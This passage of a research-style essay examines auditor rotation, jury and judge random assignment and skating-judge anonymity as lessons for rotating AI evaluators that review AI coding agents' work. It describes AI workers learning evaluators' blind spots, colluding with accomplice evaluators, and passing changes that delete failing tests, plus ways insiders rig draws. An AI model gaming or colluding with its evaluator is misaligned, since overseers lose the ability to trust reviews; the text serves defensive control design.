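The effects of the predictable and unpredictable schedules differed statistically significantly (p = 0.036), and the effect of the predictable one was not distinguishable from zero. Vendors inspected on a predictable schedule seem to have shifted their sales to markets and days that the inspectors didn't visit. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result because inspectors chose which of a group's markets to visit, partly for practical reasons.

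Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also conclude that more frequent visits worked less well, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). They suggest that vendors learned more from each visit about how to avoid a fine. Some hid the hake in a cooler, and others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it legally in August, which inspectors often accepted. After four visits, nearly every vendor who still sold hake used one of these methods.

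A coding agent could similarly learn which faults its evaluator overlooks. Randomly assigning evaluators from a varied pool might slow this learning, because a trick that works on one evaluator may fail on the next. But the Chilean experiment provides no direct evidence for this, because it varied the day of the visit, not the inspector.

The knowledge also seems to have spread between vendors. The shoppers found about 4% of vendors hiding their hake or passing it off as frozen in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected group, and none doing so in uninspected markets farther away.

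## Evidence from mandatory auditor rotation

Listed companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. An auditor that has worked for a company for many years may stop questioning what the company's managers say, or overlook a misstatement to keep a valuable client. This is known in EU law as the "familiarity threat", and CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, quotes it in its guidelines as a reason for limiting how long an auditor can stay.

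Governments have tried two kinds of mandatory rotation. Partner rotation replaces the senior accountant who leads the audit and signs the report, but the audit firm keeps the client. Firm rotation replaces the audit firm. For the software company, partner rotation is like switching to another evaluator from the same provider, and firm rotation is like changing providers.

### The rules in 2026

The United States requires audit partners to rotate but lets a company keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, bars the lead and reviewing partners from serving the same company for more than five years in a row. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed exempting many more companies from the Act's requirement that auditors report on a company's internal controls.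 The changes described in Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* don't include partner rotation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), which is still in force, requires listed companies, banks and insurers to rotate audit firms. The limit is ten years, though member states may set a shorter one, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*. According to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, a country can extend the limit to 20 years if the company holds a public tender when the first period ends, or to 24 if the company then appoints at least two auditors to produce a joint report.

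Extensions by tender weaken the rule considerably, because the existing auditor can win the tender. Accountancy Europe's *Audit Rotation 2022* (2022) counted 18 European countries that allowed such extensions, 15 of them by ten years. The European Commission plans to propose changes to the supervision of audit firms in early 2027. ECO's *Iniciativa de Bruxelas para reformar supervisão das auditoras europeias será conhecida no* (2026) describes plans for more consistent supervision across countries but mentions no change to the time limits.

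South Korea goes further by having a regulator designate a company's auditor for three years after six years of free choice. The system applies to companies on the two main stock markets and to some large, owner-managed unlisted companies.

| Place | Main limit | Where the replacement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Five years for the lead and reviewing partners | The same audit firm |
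| China | Five years for the partners who sign the audit | The same audit firm |
| European Union | Ten years for the firm, or up to 24 with extensions | A firm that the company chooses |
| South Korea | Six years of free choice, then three with a designated firm | A firm that the regulator chooses |

### What happens just before and after a change of partner

The most informative study of partner rotation is Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* It used Chinese records of audit adjustments, the corrections that an auditor requires before a company publishes its accounts. Most researchers see only the published accounts and can't tell what the auditor changed.

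ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reports that auditors made adjustments in 77% of audits in a partner's final year and 75% in a new partner's first year, compared with 66% in years unaffected by mandatory rotation. Nearly twice as many adjustments lowered profits as raised them, and the downward ones cut reported profit by 16.2% on average.

The first-year increase is consistent with a new partner noticing things the previous one had stopped seeing. The final-year increase needs another explanation, because the partner hasn't changed yet. Lennox and colleagues describe a "peer review effect", in which a partner who expects a successor to look through the files corrects problems first. Repeated-game theory also predicts a final-year increase, because a departing partner can expect few future favours from the client and so has less reason to be lenient. The adjustment figures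 can't distinguish between these two explanations.

They also can't show whether auditors became stricter or companies' draft accounts got worse. A company might submit weaker drafts during a handover, for instance if its staff are busy explaining the business to a new partner. The software company's count of flags has the same problem.

If auditors are stricter only around the change, the average benefit is modest. Over a five-year term with one first year, one last year and three ordinary years, these rates give an average of 70%, compared with 66% without rotation. More frequent changes would put more years next to a change, but each change might have less effect if partners no longer had time to learn the client's business.

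China also allows partners to return to a client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* finds that partners were more likely to return to clients that had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended. Partners who returned tended to treat their former clients favourably. This suggests that some relationships survive the break and that companies may welcome an old partner back after a stricter replacement.

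The theory of repeated meetings shows why a two-year break may achieve so little. Suppose a partner and a client trade favours worth 1 to each of them per year, a betrayal gains an extra 0.5, and both discount the future by 10% a year. Without rotation, the betrayer loses 9 in future favours. If the partner is certain to return for another five years after each break, a betrayer in the last year before a break loses about 5.7, far more than the 0.5 gained, so the agreement holds. If the partner never returns, a betrayer in the final year loses no future favours.

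The benefits of partner rotation also seem to depend on local conditions. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 listed Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a mandatory change, most clearly in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. It did not improve where legal institutions were stronger or a few large firms dominated the market. Similarly, in the Indonesian bribery experiment, rotation seemed to add little once audits already deterred bribery.

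### Changing the whole firm in Italy and South Korea

Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, long before the EU did. Its rules let a company appoint an auditor for three years and renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) compared fees and working hours at different stages of this cycle.

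Departing auditors did not reduce their effort in the final year, and their fees were 7% above normal. Incoming auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year but charged 16% less, so they earned about 28% less per hour. They later recovered the discount by charging more than normal. The quality of the audited profit figures was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

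China rotated partners and Italy rotated firms, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. A new partner takes over existing files and usually works with colleagues who know the client, while a new firm has to learn the client's business from the beginning. The studies also used different measures of quality, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, studied the same Italian system and found that auditors became more conservative in their third term. Auditors can't be reappointed after that term, so they may have less reason to please the company than in their first two. The result is consistent with backward induction from a known end date, but it could also be explained by auditors knowing the client better by the third term.

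The second Italian study measured audit quality using accruals, as many studies of auditing do. Accruals are amounts a company records before the cash moves, such as a sale that the customer hasn't yet paid for. Managers have some freedom in estimating them, so unusually large accruals may indicate that they have exaggerated profits. Researchers predict a normal level from figures such as the company's sales and treat the remainder as abnormal, although it also includes real changes in the business that the prediction missed.

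From 2006 to 2010, South Korea required companies to change audit firms after six years. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) compared audits before and after the rule began. Abnormal accruals did not change significantly in companies that had to replace their auditor. Audit fees and hours rose in these companies, but also in those that kept their auditor, so some of the increase probably had other causes or came from a wider effect of the rule.

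### When the regulator chooses the auditor

South Korea introduced its present auditor designation system after an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. According to Ji's *Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years (Comprehensive)*, the fraud amounted to 5.7 trillion won and the company's auditor had overlooked it. The Financial Services Commission's *Revision to the Act on External Audit of Stock Companies* (2017) shows that the same reform moved the right to appoint an auditor from managers to the company's internal audit body, so any improvement since then could come from either change.

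Under periodic designation, the regulator automatically assigns an auditor to a company that has chosen its own for six years. The regulator can also designate an auditor at any time for a specific reason, such as repeated losses, a sanction or a planned stock-market listing. *금감원, 내년 1193개사 감사인 지정 예고* (양, 2026) reports that the regulator notified 1,193 companies of designations for the 2027 financial year, 404 of them periodic. A year earlier, 506 of 1,230 designations were periodic, according to *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies* (Asia Business Daily, 2025).

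Since May 2025, Korean companies with good audit governance have been able to postpone auditor designation by three years, which lets them choose their own auditors for nine years instead of six (Asia Business Daily, *"Auditor Designation Deferral" for Companies with Excellent Accounting and Audit Governance*, 2025). But regulators announced plans in early 2026 that include wider use of designation, according to Forvis Mazars' *Korean insights & regulatory updates*.

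Designation is closer to random assignment than anything in the US or EU rules, because a company can't reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again during those three years. It is still some way from a secret draw, because the company learns its auditor's name before signing the contract and then works with that auditor for three years. The company can also ask once, in the first year, for another firm in the same tier, a higher tier or, in some cases, a lower one. A similar right to object would double a worker's chance of reaching a single accomplice in the software company's pool of ten.

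An older form of Korean auditor designation provides some evidence of designation's effect. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (Kim and Yi, 2009) found lower abnormal accruals in companies with designated auditors than in companies that chose their own. The regulator had picked many of these companies because it was already worried about them. The comparison could therefore understate the benefit if they were more inclined to manipulate their accounts, or overstate it if their managers became careful because they knew the regulator was watching.

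Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies... 55% Decrease in Re-designation Requests* describes a survey of 156 newly designated companies, which complained of high fees and intense audits and saw hardly any improvement in quality. Foreign investment banks, Korean pension funds and credit rating agencies viewed the designation system positively. Neither opinion is conclusive, because a company that dislikes a stricter audit is a poor judge of its value, and investors don't pay the fee directly.

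The two sides also disagree about cost. Ji's article contrasts the complaint that audit costs had doubled with the reply that the cost per hour had fallen. These claims can both be true. For example, if a designated auditor works 2.2 times as many hours for twice the fee, the company pays 9% less per hour. Neither figure shows whether the extra hours uncover more errors, which is what matters.

### The case against rotation

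Opponents of rotation argue that it discards knowledge an auditor needs, such as how a company earns its money, which estimates its managers tend to stretch and where errors have occurred before. A new auditor may miss a problem that the previous one would have recognised, and the company's staff have to answer the same questions again.

South Korea has made an exception for this reason. Unlisted companies with an auditor designated for a specific reason used to have to change auditors after one or two years. The Asia Business Daily reported that critics said the frequent changes brought in auditors who didn't understand the company or its industry, which lowered quality and burdened the companies. Many of these companies can now ask to keep the same designated auditor for up to three years, according to Yang's report for 2027 (the Korean-language article above).

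The same arguments helped defeat firm rotation in the United States. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress had created to supervise auditors, asked for comments on the idea. Companies and audit firms objected to the cost and the loss of knowledge. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid the board from requiring firm rotation. The bill never became law, but the board had dropped the project by early 2014. This episode shows how strong the opposition was, but the board never tested the policy.

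Supporters can reply that most of the drawbacks are temporary. In Italy, incoming auditors did extra work mainly at the start. If hours rise 17% in one year out of ten, the average increase is 1.7%, whereas a one-year limit would bring the full 17% every year. The case for rotation is therefore much stronger at longer intervals, and it is weakest if quality takes three years to recover, as the Italian figures suggest.

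### Knowing that a successor will look

Rotation also gives the new auditor a reason to re-examine old work, because it builds on last year's figures and may be blamed for an error it leaves in place. The outgoing auditor can expect this and so has a reason to be more careful, as Lennox and colleagues suggest happens in a partner's final year.

New auditors do reopen their predecessors' work. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities to Establish Coordination Body for Auditor 'Opinion Discrepancies'* reports that when the full Korean system began, the financial authorities expected more disputes between outgoing and incoming auditors over errors in past accounts and planned a body to settle them. Some disputes may reflect real errors that the first auditor missed or hid, while others may be differences of judgment. A new auditor also has some incentive to blame problems on the old one.

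A successor's review should be a stronger check when the whole audit firm rotates than when only the partner does. A new partner who exposes a colleague's mistake also embarrasses their own firm, whereas a rival firm has no such reason to stay quiet. Yet the clearest evidence of stricter final-year audits comes from partner rotation in China. Those departing partners may have been stricter because they expected a colleague to review their work, or simply because they were leaving.

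The software company could use the same method without waiting years. Suppose it changes evaluators every month, and each new one re-reads a random 10% of its predecessor's approvals. If an evaluator had passed 20 faulty changes, its successor would have an 88% chance of re-reading at least one of them. If the successor overlooks 30% of the faults it reads, the chance of exposure falls to 77%. For an evaluator that had passed only one faulty change, that chance would be 7%, so the method works much better against regular favours than against a rare one.

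The prospect of later findings also deters an evaluator only if it has something to lose. An audit partner who leaves a client still has a career and a reputation to protect, but an AI evaluator that the company is about to delete may not be deterred. The company would have to use the findings to score or retrain the model.

### Rotation without random assignment

Few of these studies can provide much evidence about collusion. An auditor can miss an error because it was lazy, inexperienced or deceived, and the accounts will look the same as if it had taken a bribe, so a rise in adjustments after a change of partner doesn't show that the previous partner had colluded. Tianyu Zhang, a researcher on the Chinese study, told ACCA that long relationships may encourage "potential collusion", but the adjustment records contain no direct evidence of it.

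Mandatory rotation helps researchers because the law sets the date of the change, so a company can't time it to suit its accounts. Comparisons of voluntary changes can be badly misleading, because a company that changes its auditor voluntarily may be getting rid of a strict one. But companies aren't randomly assigned to mandatory rotation, and a limit that applies to all companies from the same year leaves no similar exempt companies for comparison.

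Outside South Korea, the audited company usually chooses the next firm, which is the bigger difference from the software company's plan. Gujarat's three-year limit had the same weakness. Companies and auditors also know years ahead when a change will come, so they have time to settle old favours or move a questionable transaction. The studies therefore test rotation without a random draw, and a weak result doesn't show that an unpredictable draw would fail.

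A more useful study would compare Korean companies in their last year of free choice with companies in their first year of periodic designation. The six-year rule largely fixes the timing, and the company doesn't pick the new auditor. If auditors required more corrections after designation than after other mandatory changes, the company's loss of choice would be a plausible reason. The study would have to exclude companies that were assigned auditors because of specific problems, and the comparison would be less reliable now that well-governed companies can postpone designation.

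### Which costs carry over to AI evaluators

A new audit firm spends much of its first year learning what its predecessor already knew. A new AI evaluator can read every past pull request, test result and bug report before its first review, so a company might lose much less knowledge by rotating evaluators than by rotating auditors. Reading the record still takes computing time, and a very long record may be too much for the model to read at once. The evaluator may also overlook an important detail among thousands of routine ones.

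Other drawbacks of rotation depend on what the company replaces the evaluator with. Switching to a fresh copy of the same model involves no discounted bid for the work and keeps the review standards much the same. A model from another provider may apply different standards, so a worker could have its code approved on Monday and see another evaluator reject the same style of code on Tuesday, much as Korean companies have faced conflicting judgments from two auditors. Written review criteria would reduce these disputes, though the company would still need a person or a trusted model to settle the rest.

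However, the full record can undo the benefit of rotation. If the old evaluator approved 40 changes that deleted failing tests, its successor may read those approvals and conclude that the company allows such deletions. The habit can continue without any agent proposing a deal. Old notes could pass on the kind of habit that Cahyono's agents kept through their own memories.

When handing over the work, the company could give the new evaluator the code, the specifications, the test results and the list of bugs that surfaced later, but withhold the old evaluator's verdicts and comments. The new evaluator would first review a sample of past changes on its own, and the company would then compare the two evaluators' verdicts. Some knowledge would be lost, such as the reason for an unusual but harmless exception. The company could restore it by having a human check the old evaluator's comments before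 the new one sees them.

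## Cases from juries, courts and sports judging

Courts and sports federations have long used random draws to guard against bribery and favouritism. In Athens in the fourth century BC, for example, nobody knew until the morning of a trial which citizens would judge it. Such cases show how random draws work and how people get round them. They don't show how much corruption a draw prevents, because there is no comparable court or competition without a draw.

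### Drawing a jury in Athens

*Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury* (Lanni, 2026) describes a yearly jury pool of 6,000 men aged 30 or over, probably volunteers, who could turn up on any day the courts sat. A private case usually had 201 jurors and a public one 501, and some political trials had as many as 2,501.

In the fifth century BC, Athenian jurors took seats in order of arrival until the benches were full, so a litigant could have sent supporters to arrive early. Aristotle names Anytus, a general on trial for losing Pylos, as the first person to bribe a jury.

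By about 330 BC the Athenians had replaced the queue with a draw, which they repeated every court day. Aristotle describes it in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, which he or one of his students wrote:

1. Each juror carried a wooden ticket with his name and a letter that placed him in one of the ten sections of his tribe. He dropped the ticket into his section's chest.
2. An official drew one ticket from each chest. The man whose ticket came out hung up the tickets from that chest in a column on the allotment machine.
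3. The official then drew black and white dice, each of which decided the fate of a row of five men. A white die meant that all five would serve that day.
4. Each man selected drew a counter with the letter of a court on it. He also received a staff in that court's colour, so that he couldn't slip into a different one.
5. Once the courts were full, officials drew lots to decide which magistrate would preside in each.

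The fourth step was the main defence against bribery. Aristotle says it made it impossible to get jurors of one's choice into a particular court. The Athenians also chose by lot the men who hung the tickets, ran the water clock and counted the votes, and he says this was to prevent tampering. He was describing a system of his own time, so he is a good source on its purpose, but he doesn't report whether bribery became rarer.

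As a rough illustration, suppose 2,500 men turn up for four courts of 500, and 50 of them are friends of one litigant. If jurors sat in order of arrival, all 50 could join his jury. With the draw, each friend has a one-in-five chance of being assigned to that court, so about ten would join it, making up 2% of the jury.

The Athenians also left little time for bribery after the draw, because even the longest trials ended the same day. Jurors voted in secret. Each received one ballot with a pierced stem and one with a solid stem, and covered the stems with his hand as he voted, so a litigant who had bribed him couldn't see which way he voted.

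*Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, a study of the Athenian allotment machines, notes that the successive layers of randomisation seem redundant, since jurors were assigned to their courts at random anyway. One possible reason for the extra draws is that different people carried out each step, so somebody who rigged one draw would still have faced the next.

An older anonymous pamphlet, also called the *Constitution of the Athenians* and wrongly attributed to Xenophon, argues against reducing the number of jurors in Athens because small juries would be easier to bribe and would judge less justly. The earlier panel calculation rests on the same reasoning, but the pamphlet gives an argument, not a record of what happened. Large juries were no guarantee against bribery, since Anytus managed to bribe one.

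### Random juries in the United States

The United States selects jurors at random mainly to make juries representative. Before 1968, many federal courts asked prominent citizens to suggest jurors, and they tended to suggest people like themselves. In the *Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968*, Congress declared that federal litigants have a right to juries "selected at random from a fair cross section of the community". The declaration also says that all citizens should have the opportunity to be considered for jury service and an obligation to serve when summoned, but it doesn't mention bribery.

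Under the US Code's *Plan for random jury selection*, each federal court must have a written plan with procedures that ensure jurors are selected at random. The names come mainly from voter lists. The court puts a random sample of them into a "master jury wheel", draws names from it, and sends those people a form to check that they qualify. It then draws jury panels from the qualified names.

Summoning jurors at random also makes tampering harder. An Athenian could volunteer for jury service in the hope of helping a friend, but an American can't volunteer for a particular trial, and a corrupt litigant can't predict whom the court will summon.

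Much of this unpredictability disappears after the draw, when the judge or the lawyers question the people summoned. The rules on jury service in the US Code (2009) let each side in a civil case remove three candidates without giving a reason, and the judge can remove any number for bias. In most federal felony trials, the defence can remove ten without giving a reason and the prosecution six.

Suppose 28 people are candidates for 12 seats, and the defendant knows that one of them would take a bribe. If the court filled the seats by lot, that person would have a 43% chance of serving. But the defence can use its ten removals on other people. If the prosecution doesn't know about that person and removes six of the remaining 18 at random, the chance rises to 67%. A federal jury has to be unanimous, so one bribed juror can block a conviction, although an acquittal would need all twelve votes.

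Challenges also protect honest litigants, who can use them to remove a juror with ties to the other side. The software company would face the same trade-off if it let workers object to an evaluator. It could avoid most of the problem by accepting objections only for stated reasons, such as a known fault in the evaluator, and having a human decide each one.

A long trial creates a further risk because random selection no longer protects jurors once they are seated. The same twelve people may sit in open court for weeks or months, so anyone who wants to bribe or threaten a juror has few people to research and plenty of time to do it. Federal law lets a court's plan authorize judges to keep jurors' names confidential when the interests of justice require it, but people in the courtroom can still see their faces.

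A pull request resembles a long trial if every revision goes back to the same evaluator. The company could keep that evaluator for the revisions, draw a second one at the end, and require both to approve the merge. The worker would then gain nothing by retrying, and it couldn't make a deal in advance with the second evaluator.

### Assigning judges by computer in Bulgaria

When a judge decides a case without a jury, a corrupt litigant needs to influence only one person. If the court's president chooses the judge, the litigant can also try to influence the president. Many countries therefore assign cases to judges at random. Bulgaria uses software for this, and complaints about the Sofia City Court in 2014 showed how such a system can fail.

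In Bulgarian criminal trials, lay jurors sit with professional judges. The investigative website Bivol found that one court had assigned the same juror to 24 of 27 cases before its deputy chair. Even if that juror had a 50% chance of selection for each case, the probability of being selected 24 or more times would be only about 1 in 40,000. With a larger pool of jurors, it would be far lower. According to Bivol, an inspection by the Supreme Judicial Council, which administers Bulgaria's courts, confirmed its evidence.

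Bivol calls this gross manipulation. The count rules out a working random draw, but it doesn't show a motive. A clerk might have kept calling a juror who was always available. To show that somebody benefited, investigators would also need to find a difference in the verdicts, as Chalendard and colleagues did with tax revenue at the port in Madagascar.

The assignment of a single important case is harder to check because there is no pattern to count. In November 2014 the council examined how the court had selected a judge for the insolvency of Corporate Commercial Bank, one of the country's largest banks. The council found failures in the system, according to *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*, a report by the Bulgarian news agency BTA. The court blamed internet problems for not sending the record of the initial selection, but the council found no evidence for that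 explanation.

The missing record matters because any judge could have come out of a fair draw. Only a complete record can show whether the court drew once or kept drawing until it got the judge somebody wanted. The software company should take the most care when logging draws for its most sensitive changes, since an insider may need to rig only one.

An insider can also rig a draw without tampering with the random numbers, by changing which judges are in it. Suppose a court has ten judges and a clerk falsely marks eight of them as absent, leaving the preferred judge and one other. The preferred judge's chance rises from 10% to 50%, and the log will still record a valid draw between two names. The log therefore has to include the list of eligible judges and the reason for every absence.

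The Bulgarian Institute for Legal Initiatives (BILI), a non-profit organisation, inspected how cases were assigned at the Sofia City Court and two of the country's highest courts. BILI's *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible* reports a weakness but no proven case of anyone exploiting it. The institute acknowledges that it made few visits and lacked some of the information it needed. Judges still took the risk seriously. BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately* reports that the country's largest organisation of judges wanted independent specialists to design a new system in the open.

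### Anonymous judges in figure skating

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a Russian figure skating pair narrowly beat a Canadian pair. A French judge said that her national federation had pressed her to favour the Russians in return for support for a French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew the statement, but the organisers awarded the Canadians a gold medal alongside the Russians.

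The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, responded by hiding which judge had given which mark. It also had a computer randomly choose which judges' marks would count, at first nine out of 14. Under the old system, a judge could check the published marks to see whether a partner had kept a bargain. The ISU hoped that judges would stop trading votes if they could no longer check.

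The draw was weaker than it looks because it selected which marks counted, not who sat on the panel. All 14 judges could see who else was on the panel and make a deal before the event. If two of them traded votes, both marks would count 40% of the time and at least one would count 89% of the time. The draw made a bought vote less valuable, but the buyer still had a good chance of influencing the result. It also worked against honest judges, because the computer was just as likely to discard their marks.

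In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz (2014) tested whether the reform worked. He couldn't link marks to judges after 2002, so he measured how much better skaters did when a judge from their own country was on the panel. This advantage includes both the judge's own favouritism and any votes the judge gained by trading with colleagues. It grew slightly after the reform, whereas it should have shrunk if the reform had ended vote trading and changed nothing else.

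The result is good evidence that the reform failed to reduce bias overall, but it doesn't prove that vote trading increased. Trading might have fallen while judges favoured their own skaters more openly, since journalists could no longer name them. Zitzewitz's combined measure can't separate these two effects. The ISU also changed several rules at once, including the scoring system, so anonymity may not be the only cause.

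Even so, the reform illustrates how secrecy can protect colluders. Skating judges knew each other, met at many competitions and could discuss their marks in private, so they may not have needed published marks to trust a partner. Outsiders had only the published marks to go on. The Athenians' secret ballot was different because it hid votes from the litigants who might have paid for them, and the jury consisted of hundreds of men whom nobody had known to approach the day before.

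Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* reports that Zitzewitz recommended publishing each judge's marks again, ideally in a database that independent researchers could search. Yale statistician John Emerson suggested an external review board. In 2016 the ISU voted to end anonymous judging, so spectators can again see which judge gave which mark.

The software company should therefore hide an evaluator's name from workers but show it to its own investigators, who need it to compare approval rates.

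### Where a draw can be attacked

Random selection offers little protection if the pool itself is compromised. Aristotle reports that Athens once filled some public offices by lot within small districts called demes, but the demes sold the posts, so the city moved most of these draws to the much larger tribes. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) compares figure skating, where national federations choose the judges, with ski jumping, where the international federation does. More biased judges were more likely to reach the Olympics in skating and less likely to in ski jumping. A random draw from the skating judges would mostly have chosen among people whom their federations already considered loyal. For the same reason, the team that builds the company's AI workers shouldn't decide which evaluators enter the pool.

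The people who run a random draw can also corrupt it. When Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council announced in December 2014 that it would commission new case-assignment software, the justice minister objected that the people responsible for the old system would be creating its replacement (BTA, *Justice Minister Criticizes SJC for New Case Assignment Software Public Procurement*). Information Services, which supplies the courts' current system, claims that a 2025 update made the draw fairer and more transparent (*Over 2.4 million cases and 8.7 million court documents have been generated*), but a supplier's claim about its own product is weak evidence.

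Another solution is to hold the draw in public. Bulgarian National Radio's *Judges and prosecutors to conduct checks and investigate one another* describes how officials drew lots in front of the media to choose one of 22 judges to investigate the prosecutor general. Cryptographic draws offer a similar check without anyone having to attend.

But a public draw also reveals the result early. The Bulgarian judge's name was public before she began her investigation, so anyone who wanted to influence her had time to try. The company could instead publish proof of each draw after the evaluator has given its verdict. US federal courts similarly open their jury records to public inspection after everyone selected from the wheel has finished serving.

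Exceptions to random assignment are easy to overlook because many are reasonable. A judge may be ill, related to a litigant or already handling a connected case. But each exception gives somebody a choice that the draw was supposed to remove. In 2021, seven years after the scandals in Sofia, the Bulgarian justice ministry found that courts and prosecutors were still applying the random allocation rules inconsistently, and that some procedures went beyond what the rules allowed, according to BTA's *Justice Ministry Finds Disparate Practice in Random Case Allocation*.

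Even rare exceptions can defeat a random draw if an insider chooses when to use them. Suppose the company merges 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them faulty, and lets a manager pick the evaluator for 2% of changes. A corrupt manager could send all 20 faulty changes to an accomplice while the other 980 were assigned fairly. The company could prevent this by letting managers exclude an evaluator only for a recorded reason and drawing the replacement at random from the remaining evaluators.
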